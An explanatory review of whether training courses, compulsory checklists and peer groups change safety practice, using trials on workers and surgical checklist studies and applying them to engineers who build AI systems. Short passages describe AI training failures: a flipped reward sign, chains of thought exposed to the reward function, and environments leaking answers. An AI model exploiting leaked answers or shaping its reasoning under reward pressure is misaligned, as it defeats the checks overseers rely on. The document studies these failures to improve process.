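# Changing engineering safety practice: training courses, checklists and peer groups

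## What counts as a lasting change in safety practice?

Safety practice is what people do at work that makes harm more or less likely, as opposed to what they know or say about safety. Employers who want to change it mostly use a short training course, a compulsory checklist, or time for colleagues to learn from one another. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mainly on nurses, surgeons, teachers and factory workers. They have tested them much less on engineers, and even less on engineers who build AI systems.

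An episode at the AI company OpenAI illustrates the choice a manager faces. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training a language model to write text that people rate highly, describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward, the number that training tries to raise. This alone would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped a penalty that keeps the model close to its original way of writing, so the model produced coherent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

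Call that a near miss, and suppose that the team's manager wants to prevent the next one. She can book a one-day course, impose a checklist before every long run, or give the engineers a few hours a month to study failures together. (The paper itself suggests something like Toyota's Andon cord, so that any of the people rating the text could halt a bad run. That is closer to an engineering control, a change to equipment or software that removes a hazard without relying on anyone's memory.)

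### What each method assumes is missing

A short training course is instruction with a fixed end, set by someone other than the learner and lasting from minutes to a few days. Its use rests on the assumption that people lack knowledge or skill. A mandated checklist is a list of steps or questions that an employer, regulator or publisher requires people to complete at a set point in the work. It is meant for people who already have the knowledge, and helps them remember and pay attention at the right moment.

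In a self-directed peer study group, colleagues of similar standing meet repeatedly and choose for themselves what to study and what to try. The supposed gap here is in the team's shared norms and its judgement of cases that no rule covers. A group with a trained leader or a set programme of material is a facilitated peer group. The distinction matters because a good result from a facilitated group may be due more to the leader than to the peers.

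Safety regulators sort human failures in a way that fits these assumptions fairly well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Some errors are slips (pressing the wrong button) or lapses (forgetting a step). These happen during familiar tasks, often to highly trained people, and HSE says training cannot eliminate them. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, lists checklists, reminders and independent cross-checks among the remedies for slips and lapses. It treats mistakes separately, as cases where someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right, and training courses seem better suited to those. Violations come from neither ignorance nor forgetting, so if any of the three methods reduces them, it is probably peer groups, which work on norms.

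The OpenAI team didn't need training on which way a reward should point. The flipped sign looks like a slip, and a checklist item such as "read ten sample outputs before leaving a run overnight" would have had a fair chance of catching it. But if the team left runs unwatched because everybody did, people could have ticked the box without reading anything. A manager who chooses a method is therefore assuming a cause for the problem, whether or not she has thought about it.

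### The ladder of outcomes

Evaluators usually divide the possible results of a safety programme into four stages. People first gain knowledge, then change their attitudes, then behave differently on the job, and finally suffer or cause fewer injuries or failures. Transfer of training means using on the job what was learned in a course, and it is the step from the first two stages to the third.

The best-known attempt to fill in the ladder for safety courses is *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012). Robson and colleagues found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, discarded results of limited quality, and expressed the rest as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained workers divided by the spread of individual scores.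 If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means the average trained worker does better than about 84% of untrained ones.

| Rung | Trials of fair or good quality | Median *d* | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Health (symptoms, illness, injury) | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient |

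In the table, the two lowest levels are rated insufficient only because so few decent trials measured them; the effects were large. The top level had enough trials, but their effects pointed in different directions, and the median fell below even the modest threshold of 0.15 that the reviewers had set in advance.

Six of the 13 effect sizes behind the behaviour figure come from a single Swedish trial by Eklöf and colleagues, which gave office workers or their supervisors one session of feedback on ergonomic and psychosocial hazards and measured the result by questionnaire. The rating still holds when each trial counts only once. The Swedish programme succeeded on one rung and failed on the next: reported behaviour improved greatly in all three versions (*d* between 0.95 and 2.36), but the estimates for muscle and joint symptoms tended in the wrong direction in all three.

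Stephenson (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Training*, a summary for the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, takes the lack of better health despite better behaviour partly as a sign that training is not enough without management commitment and a wider programme for finding hazards. That may well be right, but five small and mostly short trials cannot establish it. People may have changed the wrong behaviour, or changed the right one too little, or there may have been too few injuries to show an effect.

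People can also know a safety practice without following it. In *Compliance with hand hygiene practices among nursing staff in secondary healthcare hospitals*, Al-Anazi, Al-Dhefeery and colleagues (2022) surveyed 765 nurses in Kuwait about the World Health Organization's five moments at which a nurse should clean her hands. Nearly all (98.6%) had heard of the five moments and 68.5% could list them correctly, but observers on the wards saw nurses clean their hands at only 25% of some 2,300 such moments. A course that taught the remaining third to list the moments would have produced good test scores without solving the larger problem of nurses not cleaning their hands when they should.

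### What a study of lasting change has to measure

Fixing an error does not by itself change safety practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at the AI company Anthropic during the training of Claude Mythos. The error exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, to the reward function. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A separate, smaller error had already exposed some of this reasoning in one of those two models, and Redwood, an outside critic, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error. Whether or not Redwood is right about this case, its test is sensible. A change in practice is lasting if it still holds later, on other work, when nobody is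 thinking about the original incident.

So a study has to measure behaviour again after the programme ends. Measurements on the last day show what people do while somebody is still reminding them, but can't show decay, the loss of a skill or habit over time. One Swedish trial in the training review ran a year of discussions about violence against health care staff and measured the results at the very end. The six trials behind the "strong" rating for behaviour had follow-ups of two weeks to six months, so they are strong evidence that courses change behaviour for a while. By comparison, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, another systematic review, classes a follow-up of 12 to 36 months as "medium-term".

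The study also has to observe behaviour, because people's reports of their own are unreliable. In Kuwait, 69.5% of the nurses said they always cleaned their hands in four situations, while observers recorded compliance on 25% of occasions. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first counts nurses and the second counts occasions. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, used percentages of occasions for both. In the German surgical clinics they studied, physicians said they disinfected their hands before 93.4% of aseptic tasks, such as changing a dressing, but observers recorded 31.7%.

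Evaluators cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount, because the degree of exaggeration varies. The gap between physicians' reported and observed rates ranged from about 12 to 62 percentage points, depending on the occasion. It was widest for the aseptic task, where practice was worst. Nurses and physicians reported almost identical rates for that task, but the observed rate for nurses was 24 points higher, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed. Fewer than a third of the staff answered the survey, and the observers worked openly, which if anything raised the observed rates. Half of the six behaviour trials in the training review relied on questionnaires.

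### Comparison groups and the background trend

The simplest way to evaluate a programme is to measure before and after it. Goodacre, a professor of emergency medicine, calls this an uncontrolled before-and-after study; adding a group that did not get the programme makes it a controlled one. Without that group, the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime can be mistaken for the programme's effect. In Canadian HR Reporter's *How effective is health and safety training?*, Lynda Robson lists other possible explanations for a change seen after a new course: a new manager, a new work process, or other safety initiatives already under way.

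A background trend is improvement that would have happened without the programme. In an invented example, ten of a company's twenty engineering teams attend a one-day course in January. Between December and June, the share of their risky code changes reviewed by a second person rises 15 points, from 40% to 55%. Over the same months, the share for the other ten teams rises from 41% to 54%, perhaps because a competitor's outage was in the news. That 13-point rise is the background trend. It leaves about two points that could be due to the course, and with so few teams even those could be chance.

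The same thing has happened with real programmes. In the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a programme in English hospitals, nurses' monitoring of patients improved markedly between 2007 and 2009, but it improved just as fast in the comparison hospitals. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this the rising tide. The comparison hospitals are unlikely to have copied the programme as part of the study, because the researchers chose them afterwards and worked from old records. Chen and colleagues point out that safety programmes coincide with wider improvement because organisations launch and evaluate them when everyone is already worried about the problem.

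When a manager acts after a near miss, it is also hard to tell whether the action caused any improvement that follows. Unusually bad spells tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The Health Foundation's *Why before-and-after analyses can give misleading results* (2018) gives the example of patients whom doctors referred to special care teams after a run of emergency admissions. Their admissions then fell, but so did those of similar patients who had not been referred. Similarly, a team that has just had its worst quarter in years will probably have a better one next, whether or not it takes a course.

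The strongest common protection is the cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, to a method. It uses groups because colleagues share habits, and a nurse back from a course will talk to the rest of the ward. Because allocation is random, trends and bad spells should affect both sides alike. The MERIT trial tested emergency teams that hospital staff could call when a patient was getting worse. In hospitals with the teams, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions, which would have looked like progress in a before-and-after study. In hospitals without them, the rate fell by 1.41 per 1,000, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

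Studies with weaker designs tend to find larger effects. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, a review of training and injuries, includes an uncontrolled study of behavioural feedback in two Italian factories, where injury rates fell by 52% and 68%. It also includes a cluster randomised trial in six Indian stone quarries, where eleven sessions of education and counselling were associated with a fall of 12%. The 12% is easier to believe because the trial was randomised, although six quarries is a very small number of groups. The programmes also differed, so study design may not explain the whole gap.

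Controlled trials also have limits. Chen and colleagues warn that a null result during a period of general improvement leaves open whether the method would work where nothing else was improving. *Systematic reviews of workplace injury interventions* argues that controlled trials are poorly suited to slow and sustained effects, and cannot be run at all when a law reaches every workplace at once. Years of good injury records may therefore reveal more about whether a change lasts than a well-run trial that stops at six months, but analysts need to model the trend in those records. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a trial that introduced a programme to different groups at different times. A small apparent benefit changed direction once the analysts adjusted for time, though the adjusted result was too imprecise to show harm.

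### From hospitals and quarries to engineers

One reason to use evidence from other occupations is that good trials on engineers are scarce. A better reason is that nurses, teachers and quarry workers, like engineers, are trained people with habits, deadlines and colleagues, and they forget steps and overrate themselves in ways that have little to do with their particular jobs. The evidence applies least well where their work differs from engineering.

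Serious engineering failures are rare. Suppose each team has one every five years, and a trial follows twenty trained and twenty untrained teams for a year. The untrained teams should have about four failures. If the course halves the risk, the trained teams should have two, but a gap of that size often arises by chance. Evaluators therefore have to measure only behaviour and assume that it prevents harm. A great deal of infection research supports that assumption for hand hygiene, but there is much less evidence for many engineering rituals.

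Feedback in engineering can also be slow or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, reports that a model's reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The dashboard showed the reward, and the problem was found only by measuring accuracy separately. This is a particular problem for peer groups, because colleagues who compare notes on a misleading number may simply make each other more confident.

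Whether a checklist works also depends on the task. A nurse meets the same five moments every shift, so a short list can cover them. Much engineering is design work, where the next hazard may be one that nobody has written down. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that learns by attempting tasks in simulated working environments. The team audited those environments before training began, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some environments leaked the answers, one of them through the project's own version history, and others contained broken tasks. A checklist could include those faults afterwards, and the next run might well repeat some of them, but writing the list beforehand would have been much harder. A checklist result from an operating theatre therefore transfers best to the parts of engineering that repeat, such as releasing software or starting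 a long training run.

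## What do short training courses change, and for how long?

Most safety courses tested in randomised trials are much shorter than the one-day course an engineering manager might book. In Robson and colleagues' review, 23 of the 34 programmes with a known number of sessions had only one. Of the 28 sessions with a known length, 12 lasted less than an hour and only seven lasted three hours or more. Lectures were the most common component. Most learners were experienced workers, and nearly half of the 22 trials dealt with ergonomics, such as how to sit at a screen or lift a load.

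All five trials that compared the knowledge of trained and untrained groups found a significant gain from training. The median effect of 2.52 in the previous section's table is probably too high, though, because it comes from two trials that tested people soon after training. One tested home workers as soon as they had finished a 45-minute computer course (*d* = 3.58), and its lead author had a commercial interest in the product. The other tested university staff two weeks after six hours of teaching (*d* = 1.45).

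Some evidence suggests that knowledge lasts longer than that. In an American trial, IT staff who attended a one-hour seminar on office ergonomics, or spent 45 minutes on videos and pamphlets, still knew more than untrained colleagues 15 months later. But the researchers randomised only three work groups, one to each condition, so any other difference between the groups could explain the result.

Injuries are harder to reduce. In one trial, American supermarket workers had 15 minutes of hands-on training in using box cutters. Over the following year the effect on injuries was 0.06, an estimate too imprecise to rule out either a useful benefit or some harm. Robson and colleagues' overall median for health was slightly negative, but the negative results came from two trials that asked office workers about aches and pains. The effects in the three trials on farm accidents, box cutters and skin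 disease were all slightly positive, at 0.05 or 0.06. These three trials are a better guide for engineers, whose failures are incidents rather than aches and pains, but the effects they found are still close to zero.

### Do more active courses work better?

Many trainers believe that people learn safety by doing rather than by listening. The main support for this is *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, a 2006 review by Burke, Sarpy and colleagues. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, which presents a way to measure trainees' engagement, summarises the review's three categories of training method. Lectures, videos and pamphlets are the least engaging, feedback and interactive computer lessons are more engaging, and hands-on demonstrations with active participation are the most engaging.

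Burke's team found that more engaging training produced larger gains in knowledge, and that highly engaging training did more to reduce accidents and illness. They argued that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging. Their results for behaviour were mixed but tended to favour more engaging training.

Robson and colleagues also asked whether more active courses work better, and could not confirm that they do. Seven trials in their review compared a more active course with a less active one, and four of these were of adequate quality. Three of the four measured behaviour, with a median difference of 0.06, below the reviewers' threshold of 0.10. This means the average person in the more active course behaved more safely than about 52% of those in the less active one, where 50% would mean no difference.

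The reviews disagree partly because they made the comparison differently. Burke's team compared the average result of all the highly engaging courses with that of the less engaging ones, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Suppose that courses on handling knives have an effect of 1.0 and courses on posture an effect of 0.2, whatever the teaching method. If eight of ten hands-on studies are about knives and the rest are about posture, their average effect is 0.84. If only two of ten lecture studies are about knives, their average is 0.36. Hands-on teaching would then appear more than twice as effective as lectures, even though the teaching method makes no difference in this example.

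Robson and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only trials that tested both kinds of course on similar people. They also used only randomised trials. Burke's team covered studies from 1971 to 2003 and included quasi-experimental ones, which do not assign people by chance. When Burke's team looked only at studies with a comparison group, the average effect on health was a modest 0.25, and it appeared only for highly engaging courses.

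Even so, 0.25 would have exceeded Robson and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 for health. They also checked 11 non-randomised studies that met their criteria in every other way, and found that the methodological quality was similar to that of the randomised trials. Their stricter rules may therefore have excluded more information than the reduction in bias justified, and they suggest that future reviews consider including such studies.

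The head-to-head trials were also a weak test of active learning. Two of the three that measured behaviour were about hearing protection:

- In one, 612 American construction workers had either a 43-minute computer session tailored to their own hearing and habits, with practice in using ear protection, or a 33-minute session built around a commercial video. Both groups received their hearing test results.
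- In the other, 2,219 car factory workers had half an hour of interactive computer training or half an hour of video.

The remaining trial was almost certainly one in which American dairy farmers attended either a three-hour pesticide session, with a demonstration and practice, or a standard recertification meeting. None of the trials tested anything like a day spent rehearsing an emergency. Stephenson is right to conclude only that the trials could not confirm that a single session of highly engaging training changes behaviour more than a single less engaging one.

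Timing may matter as well. The researchers measured behaviour a year after the sessions for the construction workers, and six to 18 months after for the factory workers. Those intervals are longer than in any of the trials behind the "strong" rating for behaviour. A livelier half hour could have changed behaviour for the first month, but it is impossible to tell from these trials whether an effect faded before the researchers checked or never existed.

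The categories are rather imprecise, and both teams assigned courses to them afterwards, from published descriptions. Burke's team put feedback in the middle category, but Robson's team classed the Swedish office programme, which consisted of feedback and discussion, as highly engaging. Robson's team gave a middle rating to a German course that included hands-on practice with individual feedback.

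A later analysis suggests that the severity of the hazard matters too. Burke and his colleagues combined 113 safety training studies covering 24,694 workers in 16 countries (Burke 2011). When the hazard was severe, hands-on and simulation training improved knowledge and safe behaviour considerably more than lectures or web-based training did. One plausible reason is that people who rehearse a fire or a toxic leak may come to dread it, and so take the procedure more seriously than people who have read about it on a slide.

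If that is right, the two reviews conflict less than they seem. Noise damages hearing gradually and without much drama, so trials of ear protection are a poor test of an advantage that depends on severe hazards. The trials also provided no usable comparison of knowledge, one of the outcomes on which Burke's team had found a clear advantage. But the 2011 analysis combined many different studies, so people who face severe hazards may simply have received better courses.

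On balance, the evidence favours practice over a lecture of the same length when the hazard is serious, but it does not show that making a short course more active is enough to make safer behaviour last.

### From the course to the job

Robson and colleagues used a model in which the outcome of training depends on the learner, the course and the workplace, so people may not apply what they learned at work even if the course was well taught.

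These trials provide little evidence about which learners benefit most. In a Canadian trial, university office staff took two three-hour sessions on ergonomics. Six months later, the effects on behaviour were only slightly larger for staff under 40 (about 0.3) than for older staff (0.18 to 0.28).

Course design seems a more promising place to intervene, and the obvious improvement is to have people practise where they will use the skill. The Canadian staff assessed workstations as part of their course, and their behaviour improved. But two trials of lifting technique show that practice on site is not enough. In Danish elder care, instructors gave two four-hour sessions, then watched staff at work and gave them feedback. Over the next nine months, the effect on behaviour was slightly negative compared with staff trained on an unrelated topic. A Dutch airline gave its cargo workers five hours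 of lifting instruction over 12 weeks, some of it in their own work areas, with no significant effect on their health six months later.

The Danish trial makes it hard to assume that such coaching works, but it doesn't prove that coaching fails, because the reviewers thought the trial too weak to count towards their conclusion about behaviour.

The Swedish office programme offers a hint about the workplace. Each version gave much the same kind of feedback on working conditions, but to a different audience:

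| Who received the feedback | Length of session | Effect on two measures of reported behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers | 38 minutes | 1.09 and 0.95 |
| Supervisors only | 61 minutes | 1.71 and 1.35 |
| The whole work group | 85 minutes | 1.98 and 2.36 |

Chance could have produced the ordering, because each estimate has a standard error of about half a unit or more. The group sessions were also more than twice as long as the individual ones, which could also explain some of the difference. People may still change more when their colleagues have heard the same message and can act on it together.

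An engineering team could run into the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer learns on a course to read sample outputs before leaving a training run overnight. To do this the following week, she needs a tool that displays the samples and a team leader who will accept the delay. Without these, a better course won't help much. Stephenson suggests that more effective training may have to include supervisors, foremen and owners, and says that the factors affecting transfer still need research.

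### How long do the effects last?

The six trials behind the "strong" rating for behaviour differed in when and how they measured it. Comparing them gives a rough picture of how behaviour changes over time.

| Learners | Programme | Follow-up | Measure | Effect on behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American university computer users | Two three-hour sessions | 2 weeks | Observation | 1.16 |
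| American hospital nurses | Self-paced computer course | 8 weeks | Observation | 1.25 |
| Danish elder-care staff doing wet work | Two four-hour sessions for trainers, then a coaching meeting | 5 months | Questionnaire | 0.42 |
| Canadian university office staff | Two three-hour sessions | 6 months | Observation | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Swedish office workers | One session of feedback | 6 months | Questionnaire | 0.95 to 2.36 |
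| Danish farmers | Half-day farm inspection and one-day course | 6 months | Questionnaire | Positive, size not calculable |

In the three trials that used observers, the effect of training was above 1 within two months and about 0.3 or less at six months, which looks very much like decay. Comparing the first and fourth rows is particularly suggestive because both trials gave university computer users six hours of ergonomics training in two sessions.

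But this comparison has the same flaw as averaging different courses to compare teaching methods. The trials had different instructors and scored different behaviours, and the Canadian course may have been less effective from the start. The Swedish results don't fit the pattern, perhaps because the office workers were reporting on themselves.

Researchers have to assess the same people several times to measure decay properly. Two of the trials in the review did so. The Danish lifting trial found no initial improvement, so it could not show how long one would last. The other trial followed staff at an American travel reservation centre at three, six and 12 months, but the reviewers judged its quality too low to include in their verdict. The best available evidence therefore shows that short courses can still affect behaviour after about six months, but there is very little evidence about what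 happens after that.

When the effects of training fade, the usual remedy is a refresher. The car factory trial was designed to test this by giving workers a booster session after 30 days, after 90 days, at both points or not at all. Robson and colleagues asked whether training works and whether active training works better, so they did not consider the boosters in their conclusions.

The reviewers draw attention to one programme that spread its teaching over three years. Frequent handwashing makes skin damage a common hazard of nursing. At 14 German nursing schools, researchers compared a one-off information sheet on skin care with seven sessions that combined lectures, group problem-solving and practice with individual feedback. The effect size for skin health was 0.60, meaning that the average student on the long course did better than about 73% of those who had received the sheet. This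 was the only health result in the evidence on active teaching that the reviewers accepted as sound, and they call for research into what caused it.

Repetition is one possible explanation, since students who hear the same advice every few months have less time to forget it, and can try it on a ward and come back with questions. But the long course also included far more teaching than the sheet, as well as practice and personal feedback, and a single trial cannot separate the effects of these differences. The learners were also students, who may not yet have had old habits to unlearn.

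The researchers examined the students' skin about two and a half years after the first session, apparently before the three-year course had finished, so the result doesn't show that the benefit lasts after the programme ends. It is better evidence for teaching people continually than for teaching them once.

Nobody has used these trials to work out how often training should be repeated, and they give a manager no reason to prefer a yearly course to a quarterly one. Stephenson listed the best interval as an open question in 2010. A manager could find out for her own team by tracking the behaviour the training is meant to change, such as how often people read sample outputs before an overnight run, and repeating the course when the rate begins to fall.

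## When does a compulsory checklist change what people do?

An engineer who has taken a training course has to remember it weeks later, when she needs it. A checklist reminds her every time she does the task, so in principle its effect should not fade. Hospitals have tested this idea with a checklist for operating theatres, which thousands of them adopted within a few years. Early studies found large improvements but some later ones did not, and researchers still disagree about why.

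### What a checklist is supposed to do

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the surgical checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, many of which are plain reminders. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Before the first cut, they confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete.

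Staff are also supposed to pause at each of those three points and go through the items aloud before anything else happens. This gives junior staff a turn to speak, including a nurse who would hesitate to interrupt a surgeon. Before the cut, everyone gives their name and role, and then the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff and the nurses each go over their concerns about the operation.

A nurse working through a checklist alone can get much of the benefit of its reminders. The pause and the permission to speak up are much easier to lose, because they work only if the surgeon stops and listens.

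Surgeons borrowed the method from aviation. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied how airline crews use checklists for *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a report for NASA. They recommended breaking long lists into short ones and putting the most critical items first, because an interruption is more likely to cut off the end of a list than the beginning. They also recommended that pilots answer with the actual setting, such as the angle of the flaps, rather than with "set" or "checked", and finish by announcing that the list is complete. They reported that lists fail when pilots answer from memory without looking, run several items together, lose their place after a radio call, or look at a switch and see the position they expect.

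Sometimes the crew skips the checklist altogether. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft crashed and 156 people died. American accident investigators concluded that the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which included a check of the flaps. An alarm should also have warned them, but it had no electrical power.

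The rule about answers is easy to apply to other work. For an engineer about to leave a training run going overnight, "Paste in the worst of ten sample outputs" is a better checklist item than "samples checked", because she can't answer it without looking at the outputs.

### The eight-hospital study

The surgical checklist's reputation comes from a 2009 study by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. The study covered eight hospitals in eight countries, in places as different as Seattle, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008, the researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then recorded outcomes for 3,955 more. They followed each patient until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first.

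After the checklist was introduced, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and for 56.7% afterwards.

This was an uncontrolled before-and-after study, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues considered randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms, but staff move between rooms and would have carried it with them. They reasonably argued that a background trend was unlikely to halve deaths in under a year. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the checklist itself. Each hospital also had a local leader, management support and a full-time data collector. The central team sent each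 site a video, held a conference call with its staff and visited it. They also told each local leader where the hospital's first round of data had shown weaknesses, and such feedback can change practice without a checklist.

At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% after staff began using the checklist, by far the largest improvement in the study. Yet staff there did not complete all six safety steps for any patient, either before or after the change. The checklist apparently did fix one important habit, giving antibiotics on time. Staff did this for 96% of patients, up from 30%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

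At a hospital in a rich country, staff completed all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could explain the fall, but the researchers couldn't measure whether teams held the introductions and briefings. The Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know they are being studied, could also explain it. The results did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but everyone still knew about the study.

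### Ontario: the list becomes compulsory

Ontario, a Canadian province of more than 13 million people, introduced surgical checklists without most of this support. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. More than a third of the hospitals that researchers later studied had started using a checklist in April 2010 alone.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations in total. One period ended three months before the hospital introduced the checklist, and the other began three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days of surgery was 0.71% before and 0.65% after.

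The difference of 0.06 percentage points is 6 fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, a fall of about 8% from Ontario's starting rate of 0.71%. The researchers expressed the same comparison as an odds ratio of 0.91. For an event this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so 0.91 means a fall of about 9%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.80 to 1.03, or from a 20% fall in deaths to a 3% rise.

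Applying different effects to the starting rate of 71 deaths per 10,000 shows which ones the study could exclude.

| Supposed true effect | Deaths per 10,000 operations | Inside Ontario's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 47% fall, as in the eight hospitals | 38 | No |
| 33% fall, as in the eight-hospital study's four rich-country sites | 47 | No |
| 20% fall | 57 | Just |
| 10% fall | 64 | Yes |
| No effect | 71 | Yes |
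| 3% rise | 73 | Just |

Ontario did not repeat the pilot's success, and the study was large enough that bad luck is unlikely to explain why. Urbach and colleagues note that three earlier before-and-after studies had a pooled risk ratio of 0.57, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.76. This interval does not overlap with Ontario's.

But the study could not exclude a smaller, still worthwhile benefit. If the 0.06-point difference was real, it meant roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months, or about 250 a year. MDedge's headline, *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, therefore overstates the result, as does the researchers' own conclusion that the lists "did not result in improved patient outcomes". It is safer to say that the study ruled out a large effect but could not distinguish a modest one from none.

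Other outcomes in Ontario also changed little. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, but deep vein blood clots and ventilator use both became slightly more common. With so many outcomes, chance would probably produce a few differences in each direction. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, so looking at only one of the six would have made the checklist seem successful.

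### South Carolina and Scotland

South Carolina took longer and made the programme voluntary. It invited every hospital in the state to complete twelve steps for introducing the checklist, including adapting it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, 14 hospitals took part, which together performed about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. Haynes led the evaluation, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), which this time had a comparison group.

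In the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the state's other 44 hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% (Mathias, 2017). That is a 16% fall in the first group and a 6% rise in the second. Relative to the other hospitals, the first group's rate fell by about 21% (0.84 ÷ 1.06 = 0.79). The published figure is 22%.

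Self-selection may have biased the comparison, because a hospital that works through twelve voluntary steps probably has better managers than one that doesn't, and may be improving other things at the same time. Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the programme started, which makes it less likely that the volunteers were already improving faster. But because the evaluation picked its hospitals by whether they finished, it may have picked those that happened to become more ambitious after 2010.

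Scotland introduced the surgical checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) examined every admission to an acute hospital from 2000 to 2014 using an interrupted time series, a method that fits a line to the rates before a change and checks whether the level or slope shifts when the change arrives. *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019), a news item from MDDUS, which insures doctors, reports that mortality fell 36.6% after the checklist arrived and that the rate reached 0.46 deaths per 100 procedures.

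A time series accounts for a steady background trend, because the line already includes it, but it can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes made in the same years. In Scotland, the checklist was one part of a national patient safety programme, and Medical Xpress (2019) mentions several other surgical safety measures that ran alongside it.

| Place | Design | Follow-up after introduction | Deaths |
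|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Before and after, no comparison group | Months | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Before and after, no comparison group | Months 4 to 6 | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| South Carolina | Hospitals that finished against all others | About three years | 3.38% to 2.84%; others 3.50% to 3.71% |
| Scotland | Interrupted time series | At least four years | 36.6% fall, to 0.46% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable. The South Carolina figures cover only inpatients, for example, while about 60% of the operations in Ontario were day cases, which are much safer.

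### What the records show and what observers saw

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010, and in at least 98% in every period after that. There are good reasons to doubt that those figures describe what happened in the operating rooms. If they do, the disappointing result must be due to the checklist itself.

Fidelity is how closely people carry out a procedure as its designers intended, not how often they record it as done. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, measured it more carefully than most studies. Over 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's version of the checklist. Operating room staff at ten hospitals then watched 854 operations without telling the teams they were being observed.

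The observers saw teams confirm the right patient and procedure in at least 95% of operations, and the site in 91%. Team members introduced themselves in only 30%. Teams discussed the expected blood loss in 19% and the expected length of the operation in 16%. In three hospitals, teams did the pre-anaesthetic checks in the operating room no more than 5% of the time.

In these results, teams nearly always did the checks that surgeons already took seriously, such as making sure they had the right patient. They mostly skipped the conversation that lets a junior colleague raise a problem. If Ontario was similar, the mandate did little more than add a record of good habits that teams already had.

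Biffl and colleagues also summarise other studies that set the paperwork beside the behaviour.

| Study | Record | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues, five British hospitals, 294 operations | List used in 95% of operations | Active participation in 73%; all information shared in 55% |
| Levy and colleagues | Pre-incision checks 100% complete | Most items skipped, or not done as designed |

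Some of the gap has innocent explanations. People who operate together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and the Colorado observers didn't note who already knew whom. An anaesthetist may have carried out the early checks in another room. Completing every item is also a demanding standard for a list this long. If a team did each of 19 items 95% of the time, and the omissions were independent, it would complete the whole list in only 38% of operations (0.95¹⁹), close to the 39% that a Dutch hospital achieved after the list became compulsory there. But this arithmetic doesn't explain why teams covered some items in a fifth of operations or fewer.

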